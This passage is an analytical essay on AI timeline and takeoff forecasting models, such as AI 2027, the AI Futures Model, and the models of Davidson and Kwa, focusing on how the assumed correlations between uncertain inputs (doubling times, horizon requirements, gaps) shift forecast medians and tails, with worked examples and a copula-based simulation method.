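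The horizon requirement therefore affects the date in two ways. A higher requirement raises the effective compute needed to reach the AC. It also stretches the automation curve, so AI does less of the coding at each intermediate level and effective compute grows more slowly. As a result, a pass-through of 1 in effective compute can become a larger shift in calendar time.

The interpolation between today and full automation matters a lot. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, AI 2027's horizon method put the SC in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The developers attributed about two of those five years to smaller speed-ups from AI along the way. In the old model, an AI halfway to the SC in orders of magnitude of effective compute also had half the SC's uplift on a logarithmic scale. The new curve gives much less uplift at that point. (The old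 interpolation also had a bug.)

The new model lets users choose an exponential, superexponential or subexponential curve, and it takes the requirement as a separate input. This is awkward because, as Kokotajlo noted, changing the curve may change what a horizon length means, and therefore which requirement is right. The model has no formula to adjust the requirement when the curve changes. When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months, the model predicted the AC in 2030, but he had not changed his requirement.

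Kokotajlo also argues that the requirement depends on the speed of growth. Lifland describes the argument in an AI Futures Project comparison of the forecasters' settings, though he doesn't feel he fully understands it. The argument is that the AC only has to handle tasks long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of whatever tasks come up. If this is right, faster growth should lower the requirement, and the pass-through would be above 1. The worry about checkable tasks implies that faster growth on the test suite should instead come with a higher requirement. Treating growth and the requirement as independent is a compromise between these two views, which disagree about the sign of the relationship.

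### Does an early arrival mean a fast takeoff?

The AI Futures Model also simulates the takeoff, the period after full automation of coding in which AI becomes superintelligent. The developers do correlate some inputs here, so simulations in which AI improves quickly at coding also tend to have it improve quickly at *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Other inputs affect both periods because they determine how much research benefits from automation in general.

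To measure takeoff speed, the developers ask how long each doubling of the research speed-up would take if only research taste were improving. Let $b$ be that time divided by the time for the previous doubling. If $b$ is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last. AI 2027's median parameters gave a $b$ of about 0.7. With Lifland's settings, $b$ is that low or lower in 17% of all runs of the new model, and in 35% of the runs that reach the superhuman coder (SC) in 2027.

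Bayes' rule turns this around. Compared with the other runs, those with a takeoff of the AI 2027 kind are

$$\frac{0.35/0.17}{0.65/0.83} \approx 2.6$$

times as likely to reach the SC in 2027. Someone preparing for an SC in 2027 should therefore give more weight to a fast takeoff than the overall 17% suggests, if they trust the model on this.

Compute adds to the same tendency because the forecasters expect it to grow more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that begins late has less new compute to use. In one set of tests, the takeoff from the AC to superintelligence took 2.7 years when each horizon doubling was 10% easier than the last. When the doublings did not get easier, the AC came later and the takeoff took over four years.

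Kokotajlo is not sure that this correlation is right, and wrote that he wanted to think about it more. If the AC takes a long time to arrive, companies will have built up vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to achieve it may also use compute very wastefully, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement. Both considerations suggest that a late AC would lead to an *extremely* fast takeoff.

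The two effects can coexist. Compute grows more slowly in the later scenario, but there is much more of it. The sign of the correlation depends on whether the stock of compute or its growth matters more to the takeoff, and on how inefficient the first ACs are. A run in which AI learns quickly might still have both an early AC and a fast takeoff for the reason the developers gave.

In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, thought the model was overconfident about an early AC, so he gave more weight to the runs in which it arrives late. Reweighting doesn't change the takeoff within each run, so his distribution for later milestones shifts in line with the model's correlation between AC date and takeoff. He also changed the takeoffs directly, capping the longest ones and setting a minimum of six months for a random quarter of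 the runs.

If a forecaster adjusts each milestone separately, the dates can become inconsistent. A reader commenting on the update at the AI Futures Project pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, although the second milestone ought to include the first.

### Davidson's model and GATE

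Tom Davidson studied timelines and takeoff together in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His target is AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks. His metric is effective compute, so the model needs no test suite, but someone has to guess how much compute the target requires.

Davidson separates this requirement from the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess for the gap was 10,000. He interpolates to get the requirement for every percentage in between.

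If the gap between the effective compute required for 20% automation and for full automation is fixed, cutting the full-automation requirement tenfold also cuts the 20% requirement tenfold. If the full-automation requirement is fixed instead, changing the gap moves the 20% milestone and affects the full-automation milestone only through the effect of early automation on research.

The two inputs can't sensibly be set independently over their whole range. If full automation needed only 1,000 times the effective compute of an existing AI, a gap of 10,000 would mean that an AI with a tenth of the existing one's effective compute could do 20% of all cognitive work. A forecaster who doesn't believe that has to pair low requirements with small gaps.

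*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran its simulations for Davidson. In the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, users enter a low, central and high value for each parameter, which the Monte Carlo simulation treats as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They can then specify dependence between parameters by setting rank correlations between groups of them, called "buckets", on a separate sheet.

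The code can also set the requirement and the gap together. One report runs nine scenarios, combining short, central and long timelines with cautious, central and aggressive settings for the other parameters. For these runs, a dedicated sheet supplies both values, so the user can give each timeline its own gap without having to find a correlation that produces it.

Coefficient Giving, the funder that published Davidson's report under its former name, Open Philanthropy, shows the output as a scatter plot of runs. The horizontal axis is the year AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and the vertical axis is the number of years since it could automate only 20%. The plot shows the joint distribution, including how takeoff speed varies with arrival date, which a table of percentiles for each date does not. With Davidson's inputs, the median year was 2038 for 20% automation and 2043 for full automation.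 The median time between the two was 2.9 years, which can't be calculated by subtracting one median from the other.

GATE, a later model from Epoch, also has a gap between partial and full automation. It adds an economy in which the gains from early automation feed back into AI progress and affect how quickly full automation follows, so the target depends on more than the compute trend. The AI Futures Project quotes a 2034 date for AGI from GATE with every parameter at its median. That single run has no random draws to correlate, so all the dependence in the 2034 figure comes from the equations.

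### Kwa's model

Thomas Kwa's model, published at METR, predicts when AI research will be 99% automated without using time horizons. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and treats effective compute as the product of compute $C$ and software efficiency $S$.

Section 2 gave his formula for the automated fraction $f$. The rest of the model is an equation for how quickly software improves:

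$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers. As AI automates more tasks, researchers concentrate on the rest, so labour on each rises to $L/(1-f)$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ sets how much harder software progress becomes as efficiency rises. Automation speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute, which leads to more automation.

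Kwa draws every uncertain parameter independently from a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line to a peak and falls in a straight line from it. But he doesn't draw $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ themselves. He draws their sum $s$, from 0.8 to 1, and labour's share of it $r$, from 0.12 to 0.35, and then calculates

$$\alpha = rs, \qquad \zeta = (1-r)s$$

A high share for labour now implies a low exponent for compute. If both triangular distributions peak in the middle, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ is about −0.65, although Kwa never specified one. This correlation is sensible because his views about the total returns to research and about how labour and compute divide them can plausibly be independent. Drawing $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ independently would have allowed totals that he considered unrealistic.

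A second transformation affects the date more. Kwa draws $1/v$, the slowness of automation, and the automated fraction in January 2026, $f_0$, which he puts at 25% to 50%. The model also needs the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and his formula for $f$ then determines it:

$$\ln E_{hac} = \ln E_0 + \frac{1}{v}\ln\frac{1-f_0}{f_0}$$

where $E_0$ is the effective compute of January 2026. Slow automation therefore pushes the halfway point further away as well as stretching the distance from there to 99%. The total distance is

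$$\ln E_{99\%} - \ln E_0 = \frac{1}{v}\left(4.6 + \ln\frac{1-f_0}{f_0}\right)$$

Kwa's starting growth rates, fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, multiply to 13-fold for effective compute. If that pace simply continued, the wait from January 2026 would be as follows at the two ends of his range for $1/v$:

| Automated in January 2026 | $1/v = 1.5$ | $1/v = 4.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
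| 50% | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 25% | 3.3 years | 9.3 years |

In the real simulation, the pace can change, and compute growth slows after 2029. But the comparison shows why measuring today's automation more accurately would help less than learning how fast automation spreads.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, $1/v$ and $\beta$ matter most. He concludes that a median after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high $\beta$. The model treats the two inputs as independent, so the chance that both land in their top tenth is 1%. It would be 10% if they always rose and fell together. The model could therefore understate the chance of a very late date if whatever makes software progress harder also makes automation slower.

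It also makes sense to link $1/v$ to the growth rate of software efficiency, because a more generous measure of efficiency would make $S$ appear to grow faster but would also require a larger increase in $S$ for each step of automation. Changing both leaves the forecast date roughly unchanged, while changing only the growth rate makes the date earlier just because the measure changed, which is the mistake the previous section described for time horizons. Kwa names two key uncertainties, how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to real automation, and his model treats them separately.

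### What changed when the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures forecasts show how modellers respond to new readings of a metric. Kokotajlo moved his date in April 2026, and the AI Futures Project also moved Lifland's median for the AC from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland had cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and the project lists no change to his horizon requirement.

Dividing the shift in the date by the shift in the trend would not measure the pass-through, because the forecasters also changed how they measured the trend and used evidence from outside it. They switched to METR's enlarged task suite, on which the trend was faster, and a requirement written for one suite may not be right for another. They also added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and reanalysed the older data. Their other evidence included the pace of events, which was about 65% of the speed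 in AI 2027 and implied an AC in 2028, and the even earlier dates that some respected researchers at AI companies kept predicting.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the effective compute needed for the AC, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. It did so because it had come to see the unknown horizon requirement and the dispute over superexponential growth as huge weaknesses.

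The simple version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the median case, the full model has an uplift of 32 at the AC, which would add less than one doubling. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo used horizon requirements of about 125 years and 3 years at the model's launch, which are more than five doublings apart.

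When the forecasters use uplift in the full model, they specify today's uplift and how fast it is rising, and no longer specify the AC's capability level. These inputs determine the automation curve, and the AC arrives at the point where AI can do all the coding. Because the metric and the target are now parts of the same curve, faster growth in uplift brings the AC closer by construction. The forecasters now have to guess the shape of the curve instead of the horizon requirement. For example, they have to guess whether a few hard tasks will remain long after AI has automated most of the rest.

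A commenter at the AI Futures Project objected that no speed-up of human programmers (uplift), however large, proves that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a fair proxy for how much is left. The commenter accepted some correlation but thought uplift could stall while non-programmers got AI to write their software directly, so a company might stop needing programmers well before uplift reached 32.

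For revenue, the forecasters fit an exponential curve to the leading company's annual revenue as a function of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guess what revenue would correspond to the AC. To try to account for other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much compute goes to customers, they assume that growth will slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold. Commenters objected that companies might sell far more AI without getting any closer to replacing programmers, or that competition might hold revenue down as AI improves.

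Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines their results in a mixture. If the horizon method has weight $w$, a change that delays only its date by $x$ months delays the mean of the mixture by

$$w \times x$$

When one method's mean date shifts, the share of that shift that reaches the overall mean is now the weight the forecaster gives the method. A reader quoted Kokotajlo's weight on uplift as 49.9%, which leaves about half for horizons and revenue together. However, if nearly all of the horizon method's dates already fall after the overall median, delaying them further barely changes the median.

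All three methods still use the same simulated growth in effective compute. News of slowing chip investment therefore changes every component of the mixture, while an argument about superexponential horizons changes only one. This is close to what the commenter in the previous section wanted from the common-cause objection, but the forecasters got there by adding evidence, not by correlating $M$ with $T$.

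The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. He made that adjustment by hand, because mixing three similar distributions gives another of about the same width, whereas three independent estimates that agree should give a narrower one. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if three separate teams had made the estimates, because the methods share a model and the same people guessed the parameters for all of them. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except for Lifland, who had seen what the simple uplift model gave. They admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

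The August update also corrected an error in the horizon method. To convert the trend over time into a trend over effective compute, the old code used the rate of progress that human researchers alone would have achieved. AI had already begun to speed up research, so effective compute had grown faster than that. The old code therefore underestimated how much effective compute each gain in horizon had required. It applied this underestimate to a future in which AI speeds up research even more, so its predicted date for the AC was too early.

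At the same time, the simulation began to include the time needed to train new AIs with better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also decided that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which they had left unclear before. After all the changes, their timelines were only slightly shorter than in April.

Early results suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on a set of checkable tasks. The model had no way to use this evidence, but Halstead counted it in favour of an earlier AC. He reasoned that if human-level research taste is closer than the forecasters thought, human-level coding probably is too.

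## How much does the assumed dependence change the result?

AI 2027's horizon method appears to draw the doubling time and the horizon requirement independently, while its benchmark method draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7. We can test how much these choices matter by changing the correlation and keeping every other input fixed.

The two worked examples below estimate the effect of the assumed dependence, using the inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, and Lifland's where the two differ. Neither forecaster published these calculations, which are simplified and leave out superexponential growth and the speed-up of research by AI. Both of those bring the target much closer, so the waiting times here are far longer than those in AI 2027. They are not current forecasts.

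### Doublings multiplied by doubling time

In the first example, the waiting time is the number of doublings needed, $N$, multiplied by the doubling time, $D$:

$$T = N \times D$$

Lifland's median requirement is 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so reaching it takes 16.3 doublings. His 80% interval runs from one month to 1,200 years, or 6.9 doublings either side of the median. The ends of an 80% interval on a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of $N$, the number of doublings, is 6.9/1.28, or 5.4. The doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which implies a median of 4.74 months, slightly more than the 4.5 in the published table. Multiplying 16.3 doublings by 4.74 months gives about 77 months.

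Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum has a simple formula:

$$\ln T = \ln N + \ln D$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln T) = s_N^2 + s_D^2 + 2\rho\, s_N s_D$$

Here $s_N$ and $s_D$ are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and $\rho$ is their correlation. For the doubling time, $s_D$ is 0.50, and for the number of doublings, $s_N$ is roughly 5.4/16.3, or 0.33. If the two are independent, the last term is zero and the standard deviation of $\ln T$ is 0.60. Multiplying by 1.28 and exponentiating gives a factor of 2.16, so the 80% interval runs from 77/2.16 to 77 × 2.16 months, or about 36 to 167.

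This is a shortcut, because it treats $N$ as lognormal. A lognormal *requirement* actually gives $N$ an ordinary bell curve, which has more very low values and fewer very high ones. Integrating numerically with the right curve for $N$ makes all the intervals start and end a little earlier:

| Correlation | 80% interval, shortcut | 80% interval, integrated | Median | Mean | Chance of 3 years or less |
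| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 44–136 months | 40–130 months | 73 months | 80 months | 7% |
| 0 | 36–167 months | 32–159 months | 74 months | 88 months | 13% |
| +0.5 | 31–195 months | 27–184 months | 76 months | 95 months | 17% |

The assumed correlation between the number of doublings needed and the time each one takes hardly affects the median. But raising it from −0.5 to +0.5 widens the interval from 90 months to 157 and more than doubles the chance of reaching the target within three years. This is because runs that need few doublings also tend to have fast ones when the correlation is positive, while the two inputs tend to offset each other when it is negative.

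The mean moves too, because the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance:

$$E[ND] = E[N]\,E[D] + \mathrm{Cov}(N, D)$$

The correlation matters most when $s_N$ and $s_D$ are equal, because the term $2\rho\, s_N s_D$ is then largest relative to the other two. In this example they are fairly close, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation of $\ln T$ by 21%. If one were five times the other, the same correlation would raise it by only 9%. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, derived expressions for normal and lognormal inputs to help risk analysts decide when they can safely ignore a correlation.

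The choice of marginal distributions can matter more than the correlation between them. In *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) added, multiplied and divided pairs of inputs with various distributions. The correlation had a small effect on the main part of the resulting distribution unless the correlation and the variances were both large, while changing the type of distribution could have a large effect. The choice of marginal also matters more for the median here. Replacing Lifland's requirement with Jurkovic's, which has a median of about a month and a half, lowers the median waiting time from 74 months to about 46, while moving the correlation from −0.5 to +0.5 changes it by three months.

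### Is the correlation positive or negative?

There are decent arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation. If the abilities that AI lacks are hard to train in general, progress on METR's tasks will be slow, and an AI that reaches a long horizon on them may still lack more of what real engineering needs. Long doubling times would then go with high requirements, so the correlation would be positive.

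Training aimed at checkable tasks has the opposite effect, because it shortens the doubling time on the test suite and raises the requirement. Lifland wrote that progress on neat, easily checked benchmark tasks had consistently surprised him and others, but that the effect on real work, though visible, was smaller than he would have expected. This is some evidence for a negative correlation, though it is one forecaster's impression from when AIs had horizons of minutes.

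Some of the uncertainty about the requirement is unrelated to the speed of progress. For example, if the times of METR's human testers overstate the length of every task by the same factor, the requirement rises by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. This uncertainty brings the overall correlation closer to zero.

The sign matters most when news arrives about the trend. Suppose the doubling time turns out to be 2.5 months, the fast end of Lifland's interval:

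| Correlation | Median requirement after the news | Doublings needed | Median waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 110 work-years | 19.7 | 49 months |
| 0 | 10 work-years | 16.3 | 41 months |
| +0.5 | 11 work-months | 12.8 | 32 months |

All three forecasters started with medians of 73 to 76 months. The good news shortens the forecast by about 24 months in the first row and 44 in the last. A forecaster with a negative correlation therefore responds much less to the news, as the commenter in section 2 wanted. But even with a correlation of −0.5, most of the shift remains.

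If a forecaster has no idea which sign is right and gives +0.5 and −0.5 equal weight, the chance of reaching the target within three years is 12%, compared with 13% under independence. The chance of waiting more than 159 months is 9% instead of 10%. So, at least in this example, assuming independence makes little difference for a forecaster who is undecided about the sign. It does more harm when the forecaster has a view about the sign and the model ignores it. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) points out that assuming independence without justification can put probability on implausible combinations of inputs and leave out plausible ones.

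### Adding up the gaps

The second example uses Lifland's gaps between saturating RE-Bench and a Superhuman Coder. It leaves out the time-horizon gap and adds up the other six, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large codebases | 0.5 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 0.8 | 6.0 | 45 |
| Several interacting projects | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
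| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 |
| Cost and speed | 1.0 | 6.9 | 48 |
| Anything else | 1.0 | 5.5 | 30 |
| Column total | 4.3 | 24.5 | 151 |

Adding the percentiles of the gaps generally gives the percentiles of the whole distance only if the gaps have perfect positive dependence, meaning that a run with one gap at its 90th percentile has every gap at its 90th percentile. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) states this rule for sums in general. The column totals are therefore the percentiles of the whole distance under perfect dependence.

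That shortcut doesn't work for weaker dependence, so the next table's figures for correlations of 0 and 0.7 come from approximate numerical integration and could be off by a few percent. As in AI 2027, the correlation is between the normally distributed variables that set each gap's percentile.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of 12 months or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
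| 0 | 18 months | 44 months | 133 months | 3% |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 30 months | 150 months | 23% |
| 1 | 4 months | 25 months | 151 months | 30% |

The mean is 68 months in every row because correlation never changes the mean of a sum. But raising the correlation from 0 to 0.7, the value AI 2027 used, lowers the median by 14 months and makes AI about eight times as likely to cross all six gaps within a year.

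Correlating the gaps makes early arrival more likely, as it did for the two obstacles in section 1, because the total is short only if every gap is short. Lifland's 90th percentile for the feedback gap alone is 45 months, nearly twice the sum of all six medians. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all six fall below their medians is 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one exceeds its 90th percentile is 47%. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance that all six fall below their medians rises to about 22%, because long gaps tend to occur in the same runs, leaving more runs without any.

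The bad runs are much longer under perfect dependence than under independence, as they must be if the mean stays at 68 months. The standard deviation of the total rises from about 100 months to 146. Most of the extra length is so far out in the tail that the usual summaries don't show it. The 80th percentile is lower under perfect dependence, and the two distributions cross somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles. A reader who sees only the median and the 80th percentile would conclude that the correlation had simply made the forecast more optimistic.

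A modeller who can't estimate the correlation could assume perfect dependence and add up the columns. This gives roughly the right percentiles if the correlation is 0.7, but the median is far too low if it is 0. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (2026) similarly finds that perfect dependence is not usually a good approximation for lognormal sums more generally, and that its accuracy depends on how the variables are actually related.

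### What happens when analysts ignore correlation

Analysts who add up uncertain costs have argued about this problem for decades, and they have put numbers on the error. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, starts from a project with $n$ parts whose costs all have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another. The standard deviation of the total is

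$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

Setting $\rho$ to zero gives a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For 100 parts with a true correlation of only 0.2, that is 78% too low. At the same correlation, it is 40% too low for 10 parts and 9% too low for two, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts. This helps to explain why Bukowski and colleagues, who studied two inputs at a time, found small effects. A model that splits the path to automation into many obstacles is more sensitive to the correlation than one with two inputs. In the six-gap example, assuming independence when the correlation is 0.7 understates the standard deviation by about 31%.

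An analyst can also assume too much correlation. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 among 100 parts that are in fact independent makes the standard deviation more than six times too large. If the true correlation is 0.8, the same assumption makes it 29% too small. Smart calculated the default that minimizes the average error for 100 parts and got about 0.3 when he measured errors relative to the true spread, but 0.63 when he measured them relative to the assumed spread. The choice of default therefore depends partly on whether the analyst is more worried about overestimating the spread or underestimating it.

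The error also varies across the distribution. In *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the US government's audit agency (GAO), adding a correlation of 0.9 between related parts of an airframe raised the median cost from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion and the 80th percentile by $24 million. GAO concludes that correlation matters for an organization that budgets at the 80th percentile but matters less around the 50th. Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, likewise writes that the error generally grows with distance from the median.

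This rule does not carry over to AI 2027's gaps, where a correlation of 0.7 cuts the median by about a third but barely changes the upper end of the 80% interval in percentage terms. The gap estimates are much more skewed than manufacturing cost estimates. Lifland's 90th percentile for a typical gap is five or six times his median, and few manufacturers are that uncertain about the cost of a wing. Correlation can't change the mean of the total, and the median stays near the mean when the distributions are roughly symmetric, but it can move a long way when they are very skewed.

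Sea-level forecasts are a closer comparison, because they add up several skewed and poorly understood contributions. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 experts about snowfall, melting and ice discharge in Greenland and Antarctica, and how these processes depend on one another. Including the dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. With 5 °C of warming, the median ice-sheet contribution by 2100 was 51 cm and the 95th percentile was 178 cm. Le Bars (2018), in *Uncertainty in sea level rise projections due to the dependence between contributors*, found that assuming independence understates the chance of very high seas. The total uncertainty was about as sensitive to the dependence as to the uncertainty in a single contributor, such as the Greenland ice sheet.

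For rare events, the error can be larger still. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reworks a standard engineering example in which a pressure tank ruptures if certain components fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of rupture is 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. With the same failure rates and no assumption about dependence, the chance could be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100,000, so the usual assumption of independence gives close to the most optimistic answer possible.

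Very early arrival of AI 2027's Superhuman Coder also requires several things to happen together. The assumed correlation affects the chance of this more than the choice of forecaster does, while the reverse is true for the median arrival time. Under perfect dependence, the median time to cross all six gaps is the sum of their medians, which is about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. That range is wider than the one produced by varying the correlation from 0 to 1 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of crossing all six gaps within a year, again under perfect dependence, is 30% with Lifland's gaps and about 10% with FutureSearch's, a factor of three. With Lifland's gaps, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 increases that chance from 3% to 30%, a factor of ten.

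## How is a chosen correlation built into a simulation?

Lifland and Jurkovic gave each gap a median and an 80% interval, and they also wanted the gaps to be positively correlated. A simulation can do both because a modeller can choose each gap's marginal distribution first, then add the correlation without changing those distributions.

### Sklar's theorem

The cumulative distribution function of an input, $F(x)$, is the probability that the input is at most $x$. Lifland's doubling time has a 90% chance of being 9 months or less, so $F(9)$ is 0.9, and a draw of 9 months is at the 90th percentile. Replacing every draw $x$ with $F(x)$ gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the input's distribution.

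In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that any joint distribution splits into its marginals and a function of their percentiles:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_n(x_n)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that every input is at or below its own $x$. $F_1$ to $F_n$ are the marginals, and $C$ is the *copula*, a joint distribution for the percentiles alone. If the inputs are continuous, only one copula satisfies the equation. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginals gives a joint distribution with exactly those marginals.

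*Copulas* (Ruppert, 2011) describes three special cases. For two inputs at percentiles $u$ and $v$, the copula is $uv$ if they are independent, the smaller of $u$ and $v$ under perfect positive dependence, and $u+v-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) under perfect negative dependence. The chance that the doubling time and the horizon requirement are both at or below their 10th percentiles is therefore 1%, 10% or 0%, respectively. Three inputs can't all have perfect negative dependence on each other, because if A always moves against B, and B always moves against C, then A and C move together.

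### One draw through the Gaussian copula

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated bell curves. AI 2027's benchmark method uses it for the gaps. Clemen and Reilly, in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe the procedure for a single run:

1. Draw one value $y_i$ for each input from standard bell curves with the chosen correlations.
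2. Convert each value to a percentile, $u_i = \Phi(y_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.
3. Find the value of the input at that percentile, $x_i = F_i^{-1}(u_i)$.

With two inputs, the first step needs only two independent draws, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$y_1 = z_1, \qquad y_2 = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2$$

We can apply this to Lifland and Jurkovic's horizon method, using Lifland's intervals of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time and one month to 1,200 years for the horizon requirement. Suppose the correlation is −0.5, so that fast growth tends to come with a high requirement, and the computer draws $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = 0.4$. Then $y_1 = -1$, the 16th percentile, which gives a doubling time of 2.9 months. Similarly, $y_2 = 0.5 + 0.87 \times 0.4 = 0.85$, the 80th percentile, which gives a requirement of 236 work-years. Growing from a horizon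 of 15 minutes to 236 work-years takes 20.8 doublings, or 60 months at 2.9 months each.

The same two random numbers give different runs under other correlations:

| Correlation | $y_2$ | Percentile | Requirement | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 80th | 236 work-years | 60 months |
| 0 | 0.40 | 66th | 45 work-years | 53 months |
| +0.5 | −0.15 | 44th | 5.6 work-years | 44 months |

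The doubling time is 2.9 months in every row. Over thousands of runs, the requirement has the same distribution in every row, with a median of 10 work-years. The rows differ only in how the requirement is paired with the doubling time.

Clemen and Reilly tried the method on a hypothetical airline deciding whether to buy a plane. Profit depends on ticket price, hours flown, how full the flights are and operating cost. High prices tend to go with fewer hours, so these inputs partly offset each other. Including the correlations left the expected profit at about $12,400 but reduced the standard deviation from $23,628 to $20,206.

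### Which correlation?

The $\rho$ in the first step is an ordinary correlation between normally distributed variables. The ordinary correlation between the resulting inputs can be very different. If the doubling time and the requirement always had the same percentile, each would determine the other completely, but their ordinary correlation would be only about 0.01. If they always had opposite percentiles, it would be −0.0015. So a forecaster cannot give these two inputs an ordinary correlation of 0.5 with any joint distribution.

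The ordinary correlation between doubling time and the requirement can't exceed 0.01 because the requirement is extremely skewed. Its median is 10 work-years, but a few enormous draws raise its mean to about 10,700. Ordinary correlation depends on how far each draw is from the mean, so those few draws largely determine it. Taking the logarithm of the requirement raises the highest possible ordinary correlation to 0.94, even though every run still pairs the same doubling time with the same requirement.

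Ordinary correlation is a natural measure of dependence for bell curves and their close relatives. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) traces a number of common mistakes to the assumption that correlation has the same properties for all other distributions.

Rank correlation avoids the problem. Taking a logarithm, or any other transformation that preserves order, leaves the ranks alone, so rank correlation depends only on the copula. The usual version is Spearman's, the ordinary correlation between the percentiles. For a Gaussian copula it is

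$$\rho_s = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

AI 2027's correlation of 0.7 between gaps is therefore a rank correlation of about 0.68. To get a rank correlation of exactly 0.7, a modeller has to use the inverse formula, $\rho = 2\sin(\pi\rho_s/6)$, and enter about 0.72 in the first step. The two correlations never differ by more than 0.02, so confusing them rarely matters much.

Confusing $\rho$ with other measures of correlation matters more. Kendall's tau, the other common rank correlation, is the chance that two randomly chosen runs rank in the same order on both inputs, minus the chance that they rank in opposite orders. When $\rho$ is 0.7, tau is 0.49, so the run with the longer codebase gap also has the longer feedback gap about 75% of the time. With Lifland's intervals, the ordinary correlation between the two gaps in months is 0.45. If a model's documentation gives a correlation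 of 0.7 without naming the measure, readers can't tell exactly how strongly the inputs are linked.

### Reordering the draws

The method used in most commercial risk software comes from nuclear waste research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to simulate how radioactive material might escape from a repository in salt. Its modellers expected the time until groundwater reached the waste to be correlated with the properties of the surrounding rock. In *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, Iman and Conover (1980) proposed drawing each input independently, then changing how the values are paired to produce the desired correlation.

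The computer first builds a reference table of random numbers that has roughly the desired correlation. It then rearranges each input's draws so that they have the same order as the matching column of the reference table. Here are five runs, with each input taking one value from the middle of each fifth of its distribution:

| Doubling time | Requirement as first drawn | Rank in reference table | Requirement after reordering |
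| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 months | 1.4 years | 5 | 1,200 years |
| 3.7 months | 1,200 years | 3 | 10 years |
| 4.7 months | 10 years | 1 | 1 month |
| 6.2 months | 1 month | 4 | 71 years |
| 9.0 months | 71 years | 2 | 1.4 years |

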